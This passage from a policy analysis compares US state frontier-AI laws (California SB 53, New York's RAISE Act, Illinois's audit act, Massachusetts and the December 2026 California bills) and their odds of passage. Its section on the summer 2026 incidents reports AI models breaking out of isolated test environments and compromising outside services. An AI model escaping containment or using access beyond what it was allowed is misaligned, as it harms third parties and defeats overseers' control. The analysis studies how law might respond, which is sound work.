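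The new oversight office is a more important addition. It is part of the Department of Financial Services and is funded by fees on large developers. From 2028 it will publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the law. It can also issue rules, including additional reporting or publication requirements. For example, it could require developers to send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. California gave its agencies less authority. Its emergency services office can designate federal standards for incident reporting, but its technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

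New York's office could therefore tighten disclosure requirements without a new statute. It probably could not restore the ban on deployment, because its rules have to implement an article that no longer includes the ban.

Every large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the office, renew it every two years, and identify its contacts and, if privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more of it. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. Unlike a licensing agency, the office has no power under the statute to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

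New York's law is also slightly stricter in two smaller ways. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each required subject, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. Developers in New York also need the office's agreement on how often they will report risks from internal use, while those in California can set a reasonable schedule themselves. However, New York's law lacks California's whistleblower protections.

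### Did the laws only formalize existing practice?

Statements by the bills' own backers support CSIS's view that the successful bills stayed close to industry practice. Anthropic told California's legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, and its allies called the requirements minimal compared with what companies were doing voluntarily. Supporters have a reason to play down a bill's demands, but New York's legislators also found that the major developers had made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice.

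This description is fair for the duty to publish but less convincing for other duties. Anthropic's evidence was its own safety policy and its system cards, the reports that developers release with new models. Neither shows that companies were already reporting incidents to a state agency or regularly sending it summaries of the risks from models they used only in-house. New York's ownership disclosures and fees have no obvious voluntary counterpart.

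New York's legislators found that some developers gave inconsistent or insufficient information, and California's committee noted that model cards varied widely in detail. When the law lists the subjects developers must cover, the least forthcoming developers have to add more than the most forthcoming ones.

The main reply to the claim is that the laws made a voluntary promise enforceable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the California committee, said that developers define their own protocols, publish them, "and then they will have to follow them". Before these laws, a company could abandon its framework when a competitor released something better. Anthropic argued that the temptation to do this would grow as models became more powerful, and that a legal duty would let companies compete without cutting back on safety and disclosure. Legislators also made the duty more explicit in the final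 text of SB 53 than in the July bill, adding the words "comply with" and making a breach of the framework a specific ground for a penalty.

How much this adds depends on how easily a developer can change what it promised. Both laws allow a developer to revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose new model exceeded one of its own risk thresholds could apparently raise the threshold, release the model and publish its justification afterwards. Having to do this publicly would deter some companies, but the decision would still be theirs. A $1 million penalty is a weak deterrent because it is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have this duty, although a state could seek penalties for several violations.

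Making promises enforceable also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. To counter this, earlier drafts of California's bill would have had auditors report unclear commitments, and New York's March bill required protocols specific enough for an outsider to readily tell whether the developer had followed them. Both requirements were removed before the final votes in 2025, and their loss probably matters more than the lower penalties. The laws still impose a legal duty, but the developer largely controls what it requires.

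### What legislators passed and what governors signed

California's legislature passed a standard of conduct in SB 1047, and New York's passed one in the RAISE Act, but neither governor accepted the standard. The legislatures themselves removed audits from both 2025 bills before final passage, although California's had accepted them in SB 1047 a year earlier.

Oddly, New York's legislators dropped audits but kept the heavier duty, a ban on "unreasonable" risk. Perhaps audits were easier to lobby against because they have a predictable annual cost, while the ban affects a company only if it builds something dangerous or the state sues. Legislators may also have expected the governor to deal with the ban, since a chapter amendment might soften the bill after they voted for it in June.

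The legislature's later vote for the replacement doesn't show that its members had changed their minds. Hochul could have vetoed the bill instead, and a legislator who still wanted the bar on deployment could prefer a disclosure law to no law.

Hochul's stated objection, that the standard lacked specificity, was reasonable. Developers would have had to guess what "unreasonable" meant and risk a $10 million penalty for a first violation. But she could have asked for a definition or let the new office write one. The agreed amendments instead removed the standard and focused the office's additional requirements on reporting and publication. This suggests that clearer drafting alone would not have satisfied her, at least in December 2025. That month, according to CSIS, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined funding restrictions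 for states with "onerous" ones. Some of her caution may have been a response to federal pressure.

Two Democratic governors are too small a sample to show how other governors would behave, and both accepted duties to publish a framework and comply with it. Their decisions are also little evidence of whether governors would accept audits, because by the end of 2025 no governor had received a frontier AI bill that contained an audit duty but no standard of conduct.

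## Illinois's audit law and California's stronger bills of December 2026

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois was the first governor to receive such a bill. The legislature sent him SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on June 26, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, and he signed it on July 6. It takes most of its disclosure duties from California and New York, adds an annual outside audit, and contains no standard of conduct. In December 2026, as California's 2027–28 session opened, legislators introduced bills that would let state officials issue emergency orders to developers and limit how they use their computing power. The Illinois law is good evidence that a state will go past disclosure, but the California bills are much weaker evidence because nobody has voted on them yet.

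### What an Illinois audit covers

The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Lawyers describe its scope differently. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's obligations under the whole act. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor checks compliance only with the section on safety frameworks. If DLA Piper is right, an auditor might never check whether the company reported its incidents to the state.

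The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and recommend any needed improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California audit bill that also covers the Illinois one, lists other required contents: the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, the method, the kind of information reviewed, and the lead auditor's signature.

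The developer chooses the auditor, who must be independent and have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the field has hardly any. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency could help by issuing non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

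Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, so officials may see no more than the public does. The developer must keep the full version while it deploys the model and for five years afterward, and the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

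A large developer that skips the audit or fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue.

The auditor does not have to test the model or judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test dangerous models in an isolated environment. The auditor can check that the company built the environment, put someone in charge of it and followed its own procedure. The law doesn't require anyone to determine whether a capable model could still escape. The NYU center defends this limit, arguing that experts still disagree about how to measure safety, but it also wants other states to set standards for what counts as an adequate framework.

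Vague frameworks are a more immediate problem. The center quotes one company's commitment that "we may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could find a company in breach of a sentence like that. The audits California considered in 2025 would at least have identified passages too unclear to check. Illinois does not require audit reports to identify such passages, although an auditor could recommend clarifying them.

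### Why the audit duty survived

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, and the House vote was reportedly 110 to 0. The act's text came late, in a floor amendment that replaced the whole of an existing bill before the Senate voted on May 21, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

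OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that it was too early to require audits because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. California legislators heard much the same argument in 2025 and dropped their audit requirement. Illinois kept its audits even though they were to begin in 2028, two years before California's would have, so a generous start date can't explain the different result.

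Company support probably mattered more, especially OpenAI's. Anthropic had also backed SB 53, but that bill still lost its audit clause. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 outright in 2024. With both companies in favor, trade associations could not easily argue that the audit was unacceptable to frontier developers. The requirement was also fairly easy to support, since each company would be audited against promises it had written itself.

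It may also have helped that none of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so a warning that they will leave the state is less persuasive there than in California. Pritzker signaled before the bill reached him that he would sign it, so legislators didn't have to guess what he would accept, as California's may have done when writing SB 53. He signed despite what Levi and colleagues call strong opposition from the Trump administration to state laws regulating AI developers.

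Illinois legislators also had a bill that was much friendlier to developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements. The audit bill became law in the same session even though this milder option was available, which suggests that its supporters had real political strength.

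Where California's and New York's laws differed, Illinois generally took the stricter version. It adopted California's whistleblower protections and New York's shorter reporting deadline and higher penalties for repeat violations. If later states do the same, the combined requirements will become stricter even when no legislature is especially ambitious. But all the provisions Illinois borrowed were still at the first two levels of obligation.

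So an audit duty can become law when it comes without a standard of conduct and the best-known developers support it. The Illinois case doesn't show whether one could pass over their objections. It will also be some time before anyone knows how useful the audits are. If Congress displaced state laws for three years starting in 2027, Illinois would lose its 2028 and 2029 audits, which would have provided the first evidence on whether this kind of audit finds problems.

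### The incidents of summer 2026

Illinois acted before the incidents that changed the debate. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI later acknowledged access to four other public services. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models got out of environments run by outside evaluators and into the real systems of three organizations. It disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave the model internet access.

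These events matched the concern about loss of control that state laws had told developers to plan for. They also exposed a gap in SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the official page for one of the December bills, argues that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, met California's threshold for a mandatory report. That is plausible because the legislature defined a critical safety incident narrowly, and a model can break into another company's servers without killing or injuring anyone. Much of what the public knows about the incidents therefore comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

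The sponsors of the three state laws first responded by appealing to the companies. Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, called the behavior alarming. In Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, three of them proposed a voluntary, independently verified pact among the leading developers to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Wiener could not have turned the idea into a bill that year, because California's session had closed at the end of August.

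Members of Congress cited the incidents too. Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents the OpenAI breakout as a reason to monitor how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. The bill has a Republican co-author, but it would have the government monitor such systems without restricting them.

### The audit laws Newsom signed in September

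On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two California audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires frontier developers to undergo an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". The article also quotes Newsom citing "recent incidents" as confirmation that AI needs safeguards.

SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may perform the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Both laws regulate auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813,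 describes its framework as voluntary in his announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

SB 813 had gone through several different designs by then. The 2025 version would have let private bodies certify models, and courts hearing injury lawsuits would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By June 2026, the bill instead created a seven-member state commission that would have written minimum and advanced safety standards. The advanced standards would have covered whether a system's risk was acceptable for its purpose, which Illinois's auditors don't have to assess. Amendments on August 24 deleted the commission and the state standards, and stated expressly that no developer needs an audit to operate in California.

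That was about a month after OpenAI's disclosure. California's legislature weakened its main pending AI safety bill despite the most alarming AI incidents to date, which is a reason to be careful about treating them as a turning point. This evidence is limited, however, because the session had only a week left and legislators had little chance to start again.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed those amendments but still opposed the bill. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need independent checks before building a system to approve the checkers. The California Chamber of Commerce and three other groups had made nearly the opposite complaint about AB 1405, that mandatory audits could not work while the auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". Each objection is reasonable alone, but a legislature that accepted both could not start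 with either mandatory audits or a system to approve the checkers.

OpenAI is a member of the Business Software Alliance, yet it publicly supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. Trade association letters are therefore a poor guide to what individual frontier developers will accept.

The two laws still matter for later bills. The Assembly's privacy committee concluded in July that California had failed to enact audit mandates mainly because it had no system for deciding who may audit and by what standards, not because legislators lacked interest. That conclusion relies heavily on opponents' account of their motives. But if the committee was right, the obstacle should be mostly gone by 2029. SB 813 also creates some pressure to hire an auditor before then, because it makes an audit performed to a recognized standard relevant evidence in a lawsuit over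 harm from an AI system.

California went further on children's safety. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks to child users and submit to independent audits of their compliance. Newsom's vetoes of AI bills are not always final. In 2025 he vetoed limits on employers' use of automated systems to fire workers. In September 2026, according to his office's release *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), he signed a new version that bars employers from relying solely on such systems.

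### AB 1, the ASSURE Act

Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on December 7, 2026, with the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project as co-sponsors. It would amend SB 53 and add what her office calls "substantive requirements".

| | California law now | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
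| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026 | Coverage unclear | Covered |
| Risk assessment before internal use | Confidential summaries of internal-use risks to the state | Required |
| Outside verification | None | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| Emergency orders to developers | None | Yes, by the Office of Emergency Services |

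Changing the size test from revenue to research spending would extend the rules to companies that spend heavily on training before they sell much. The wider definition of an incident and the shorter deadlines are first-level duties, and the summer's events are a strong reason to adopt them.

The embedded evaluators would be a bigger change. An Illinois auditor is hired by the developer it audits, comes once a year, and checks the paperwork against the framework. Under AB 1 the state would assign the evaluators, so the developer could not choose a lenient one, and "embedded" implies a continuing presence. This is still third-level verification, but much more demanding. US bank regulators similarly place examiners inside the largest banks.

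AB 1 reaches the fifth level because it would let officials issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a developer disclose information about one. California's emergency services office already receives incident reports under SB 53, and it would gain the power to act on them. The strength of that power depends on details such as whether an order could take a model offline, how long it could last and how quickly a developer could challenge it in court.

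The duty to assess risk before internal use falls between levels. It dictates conduct, because a company could not start using a new model in-house until it had assessed the risk. But according to the summary from Bauer-Kahan's office, the bill would not bar the company from using the model if the result was bad. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, did contain such a bar.

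### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

Senator Josh Becker's bill concerns recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI systems to build more capable successors. The worry is that each generation of models could speed up work on the next until developers can no longer understand or control what they are building. Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsors of the bill. Bonta had sued OpenAI in November over the summer's incidents, and he said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

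Under the bill, leading developers would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how they divide computing power between safety and capabilities work. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the share of computing power developers devote to self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train other models. The emergency services office would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them.

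A second article a day later, The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes the limits as a reserve power. In its account, officials could intervene only after certain findings that development was accelerating dangerously, and they might first work with companies on alternatives. They could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate it, require companies to devote a minimum share of computing to reducing risk, or delay internal deployment. A governor could sign a reserve power much more comfortably than a standing cap, because it might never be used, while a cap would constrain companies from the first day.

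A cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement, unlike a cap on the amount, would let a company use more as its total capacity grew. Under a 20% limit, a company that doubled its capacity could also double the computing it used for self-improvement. Quarterly review could correct for this, but only if officials kept lowering the percentage. Self-improvement would also be hard to define. Engineers at these companies use AI to write code all day, and some of that code is used in training the next model. Someone would have to decide how much of this counts, and the company would have most of the information needed to decide.

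McNerney introduced related bills at the same time. One would temporarily pause development of self-improving AI, and another would require continuous oversight by the outside evaluators that SB 813 provides for. That second bill would make part of SB 813, his voluntary framework, mandatory within months of its signing. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists emergency shutdown plans in the package. Frontier bills had not included such plans since the veto of SB 1047.

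The affected companies' earlier positions give some hints about how they will respond. In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the largest models in four areas, including automated AI research. He wanted the authorities to block or reverse the release of models that failed. But his example was the Federal Aviation Administration, and OpenAI has also asked for national rules. Both companies could agree that the danger is real and still argue that California's emergency services office is the wrong body to manage it. The Chamber of Commerce had objected that SB 813's seven commissioners could not have enough expertise across the whole field, and it can make that argument more forcefully about an office that would adjust research limits four times a year.

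### What introduction predicts

One member can introduce a bill without committing anyone else to it, and California's AI bills have tended to lose their strictest clauses before a final vote. The privacy committee's analysis lists four bills, including SB 53, that once required independent audits and lost the requirement. SB 813 fits the same pattern. SB 1047 was an exception, but Newsom vetoed it.

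On that record, the parts of AB 1 most likely to survive are the wider incident definition, the faster reporting and the stronger whistleblower protections. They extend existing duties, and legislators saw concrete examples over the summer of what the current law may miss. The embedded evaluators are much less certain to survive. Legislators could easily delay them, let companies choose them, or replace them with an Illinois-style audit, though such an audit would still be a real step for California. No state has enacted a compute cap, and it would be surprising if the proposed cap passed in 2027 in anything like its present form.

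The record may understate the stronger bills' chances, though, because nearly all of it predates the incidents. The state's attorney general is now sponsoring a fifth-level bill, OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed some kind of binding rules, and Illinois has shown that an audit requirement can become law. Strict bills can also help milder ones. While a moratorium and a compute cap are under discussion, a legislator can present a vote for outside evaluators as moderate.

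A new governor, who takes office in January 2027, will make the decision. Newsom's record is of limited use for predicting it, partly because he never had to decide separately on a mandatory audit for frontier developers or a power to halt their work.

California's sessions last two years, so a bill that stalls in 2027 can come back in 2028, as SB 813 did in its second year. Even a bill passed in September 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028. A federal override enacted in 2027 could therefore end these proposals before either chamber had held a final vote, and nobody would know which parts California would have kept.

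## Frontier AI bills across all states, and cooperation between states

Measuring how often frontier AI bills fail requires counting attempts outside California, New York and Illinois as well, because all three states passed frontier laws.

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, up from 634 introduced and 99 enacted in 2024. Only 28 of the 144 laws placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, while 67 dealt with deepfakes. Two, California's and New York's, concerned catastrophic risk.

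Trackers disagree about the totals, presumably because they define an AI bill differently. The Transparency Coalition (2025) counted nearly 600 bills and 73 laws up to late October 2025. That is about half of MultiState's figures, but in both counts roughly 12% of AI bills became law.

Figures for 2026 are less complete. The National Conference of State Legislatures had recorded more than 800 bills by March 20, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* later put the total above 1,500. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same point in 2025. Several legislatures, including California's, were still in session.

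These totals are a poor guide to frontier regulation. White House adviser David Sacks cited "1,200" state bills as evidence that the states were taking fifty different approaches. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), using an earlier MultiState count, replied that only 26 of the AI laws enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies.

### The bills on catastrophic risk

Only "a handful" of AI bills each session concern catastrophic harm, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, name six states with such bills in 2026: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. California and New York bring the total to eight. The table lists each state's main attempt (two for California) but omits the California bills of December 2026.

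| Bill | Party control of the state | Highest level in any version | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Democratic | 4 | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Democratic | 3 | Enacted at level 2 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Democratic | 4 | Enacted at level 2 |
| Michigan HB 4668 (2025) | Divided | 3 | In committee |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 and successor (2025–26) | Democratic | 3 | Passed the Senate, in talks with the House |
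| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Democratic | 3 | Enacted at level 3 |
| Nebraska LB 1083 (2026) | Republican | 2 | Not enacted |
| Tennessee HB 1898 (2026) | Republican | 1 or 2 | Not enacted |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Republican | 2 | Failed |

Connecticut is missing because its legislators enacted only one piece of the shared model, whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers.

Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced Michigan's bill in June 2025, so support for audits is not confined to Democrats. Her bill would require large developers to publish safety protocols and hire outside auditors, who could also face penalties. It is weaker on incidents, since developers could decide whether and how to report them, according to CSIS. A House committee approved the bill without changes in September 2025, according to *2025 House Bill 4668*. It went to a second committee in March 2026,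 the last action listed in LegiList's *HB 4668*. It will probably die when the two-year session ends this month.

The bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah would have required less. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have made developers publish and implement plans for public safety and child protection, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and protect whistleblowers. Sponsors in all three states combined catastrophic risk with child safety, which wins votes more easily. None of the bills passed. Utah's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, expects to return in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026).

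Republican-led states regulate AI in other ways. Brennen found that 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted some AI law by July 2026, close to the 69% under full Democratic control. Eight Republican-controlled states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican who wrote Texas's AI law, told Bloomberg Government that the parties disagree about whether to regulate "what AI could theoretically do". That would explain why these states have acted on chatbots but not on catastrophic risk. The White House also opposed state AI laws while these bills were pending, so we can't tell from the three failures what Republican legislators would do without that pressure.

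### The Massachusetts Senate's evaluation duty

Massachusetts could soon have the strictest frontier law of any state. S. 2630, a joint committee's version of a bill by Senator Barry Finegold, largely reproduced California's text and left outside assessment optional. It went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee in October 2025, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025). Similar provisions then went into a much larger economic development bill, and senators strengthened them on the floor in July 2026.

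The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the text of that floor amendment, would require an annual audit much like Illinois's, but starting a year earlier. It would also require large developers to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, with enough evidence for a reasonable reader to reach a similar conclusion about the danger. At least every 120 days, they would have to hire outsiders to evaluate their models for each category of catastrophic risk.

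Unlike Illinois's auditors, these evaluators would have to be given access to the developer's most capable models and judge the risk for themselves, including how far the models can automate AI research. They would also say whether they disagree with the developer's risk report and whether its redactions were appropriate, and would publish their findings. The developer would still choose its evaluators and could pay them, though not on terms that depend on the result. The attorney general would set standards for their qualifications and could publish ratings of them.

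Even so, this is a third-level duty. The amendment does not stop a company from releasing a model that its evaluators consider dangerous. A company could even release a model before any evaluator had examined it, because the timing of evaluations depends on a fixed schedule and the risk reports, not on when new models are released.

The Senate passed the package on July 24, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House had passed its own version 148 to 2, with no frontier AI provisions. Six negotiators, including Finegold, have been trying to agree on a single text since July 30, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). The bill dies unless both chambers approve a common text by January 5, 2027. In early December, the House's budget chair warned that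 lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then under negotiation between the chambers.

The Senate's vote is weaker evidence of support for the frontier AI provisions than a vote on them alone would be, because the package also covered housing, research money and happy hours. The House has not voted for the frontier provisions. But packaging also helps them, because a House member who doubts them may accept them to get the rest.

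### Base rates by level of obligation

Seven of the nine attempts in the table have been decided, and three of those produced a law with first- and second-level duties. Four of the seven included an audit requirement at some stage, and one became law with it. Two included a standard of conduct, and neither became law with it. No attempt to give officials the power to halt or limit development has been decided, unless SB 1047's shutdown duty counts as one.

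These rates change a lot with the choice of cases.

| Attempts counted | Levels 1–2 enacted | Level 3 enacted | Level 4 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decided attempts | 3 of 7 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Democratic-controlled states | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Republican-controlled states | 0 of 3 | None tried | None tried |
| Decided by the end of 2025 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Decided in 2026 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 | None tried |
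| All 50 states, with or without a bill | 3 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Party control makes the biggest difference to the disclosure rate, while the audit rate depends more on the period counted. As of December 2025, there had been three failures and no successes on audits, and Illinois passed its law about six months later. The Massachusetts talks could shift the audit rate again. If Michigan's bill dies, the rate will be two in six with the Massachusetts audits and one in six without them.

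Counting every bill would lower the rates further. Illinois legislators alone had at least six frontier bills before them in 2026, some of them probably near-duplicates, and passed one. Another, *HB4705*, would have required a public safety and child protection plan, but it went back to the Rules Committee in March. Counting it as a defeat for disclosure would be misleading, because legislators passed a stronger bill two months later.

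Legislatures and governors also differed on standards of conduct. Both bills that contained one passed both chambers, but the governor refused the standard each time. Two cases are too few to forecast confidently what either will do. If a governor had an even chance of accepting such a standard, two refusals in a row would still happen a quarter of the time.

### How states coordinate

Legislators copy each other's texts, so the states' attempts are not independent. New York's final law repeats most of California's findings and many of its definitions, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. Utah's bill used the same computing and revenue thresholds, according to TechBuzz News (2026).

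The same advocacy groups also work in several states. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which are co-sponsoring California's AB 1, promoted the bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), a critical account based on public records, reports that they hired the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in the state by mid-March. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign shortly before he introduced his bill. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reports that the Secure AI Project also defended Illinois's audit requirement against an industry group's claim that nobody was accredited to perform the audits.

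The Examiner treats these links as a reason for conservatives to be suspicious. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said that elected officials also approach the group, probably because the public supports AI safety rules. Officials and the group could be influencing each other, and advocates on many issues take a model bill from state to state. These links matter to the forecast mainly because one group's change of strategy or loss of funding could affect bills in half a dozen states at once.

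Legislators also cooperate directly. CSIS says key state lawmakers have coordinated their efforts, and the sponsors of the three enacted laws made joint appeals to AI companies after the incidents of summer 2026. The best-known formal group, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, has concentrated on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. Its experience suggests that cooperation has limits. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, including cuts to Colorado's pioneering law.

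State attorneys general have cooperated mostly to defend their states' authority to regulate AI. Forty of them, from both parties, signed a letter opposing the ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025, but the letter didn't promote any frontier AI bill.

The three laws' clauses on federal standards also help keep them aligned, since a developer could meet similar reporting duties in several states by following one federal rule. However, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says it is unclear whether these clauses reduce the risk of preemption. Illinois's clause also pushes toward stricter rules by requiring audits.

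### Does a common text weaken later laws or strengthen them?

When states copy each other, legislators can end up weakening stricter bills to match a milder law that has already passed. CSIS sees a "lock-in effect" after California enacted SB 53, because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved toward it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's change a "Sacramento effect". A governor who wants a milder law can borrow one that companies already follow, and those companies can ask why a second state needs anything different.

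Hochul might have rejected New York's standard of conduct even without SB 53. Newsom had rejected one in California in 2024, before any state had a milder law to copy. SB 53 probably had more influence on what replaced New York's standard than on the decision to drop it.

A common text can also make it easier to add duties, because legislators only have to argue about the addition. New York took California's text and added an oversight office and faster incident reports. Illinois then added audits. The Massachusetts amendment copies Illinois's list of what an audit report must contain almost item by item, then adds model evaluations. CSIS cited Massachusetts as an example of lock-in in an analysis covering events through June 2026, but the state's Senate voted for the stronger version in July.

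Company support may limit how far states can go. OpenAI endorsed the shared framework of the three laws as "reverse federalism", in which states build a national standard from below, and it supported Illinois's audits. But *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company objected to the Massachusetts proposal. If developers support new requirements only while state laws stay similar, a state that adds several at once will face more resistance than Illinois did.

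On the evidence so far, states have built on the common text in disclosure and verification, but none has used it to build a standard of conduct. The 2026 bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah didn't propose one. Massachusetts will soon provide a better test of the third level. If the negotiators keep the evaluations, the case for lock-in will look much weaker, and if they return to something like S. 2630, it will look stronger. If the whole package fails over taxes or housing, the failure will be little evidence about either effect.

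### How many states are enough?

A disclosure law in one large state may be enough. Anyone can read a framework published for California, so the public would learn almost nothing new from a fourth or fifth identical law. Similarly, an Illinois audit will examine a company's framework and internal controls, which are the same in every state.

The share of states that pass a law is therefore less important than the chance that at least one important state does. Suppose eight states each had a 10% chance of enacting a certain duty. If their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would enact it would be 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%. If all eight always made the same decision, the chance would be 10%. The real figure is somewhere between, and shared advocates, shared bill text and the same few companies move it toward 10%.

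A state's market size matters more for duties that a developer might leave the state to avoid. Withdrawing a model from Massachusetts, with about 7 million people, would cost a developer far less than withdrawing from California, with about 39 million. A strict limit on releases would therefore be most credible in California, or in several states acting together.

Laws in additional states also serve as a backup. If California repealed SB 53 or lost it in court, New York's law would still require large developers to publish frameworks from January 2027. Illinois's audit requirement has no backup unless Massachusetts passes an audit requirement too.

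Additional state laws cost developers less when the laws are similar. The Carnegie Endowment found that, because California and New York had aligned their laws, developers did not yet face the substantial extra compliance burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. Engine, which advocates for startups, objects that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of AI rules. This is a fair objection to state AI law in general, but it hardly applies to the frontier laws, whose main duties cover only large developers.

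## Federal pressure and constitutional limits that remain without preemption

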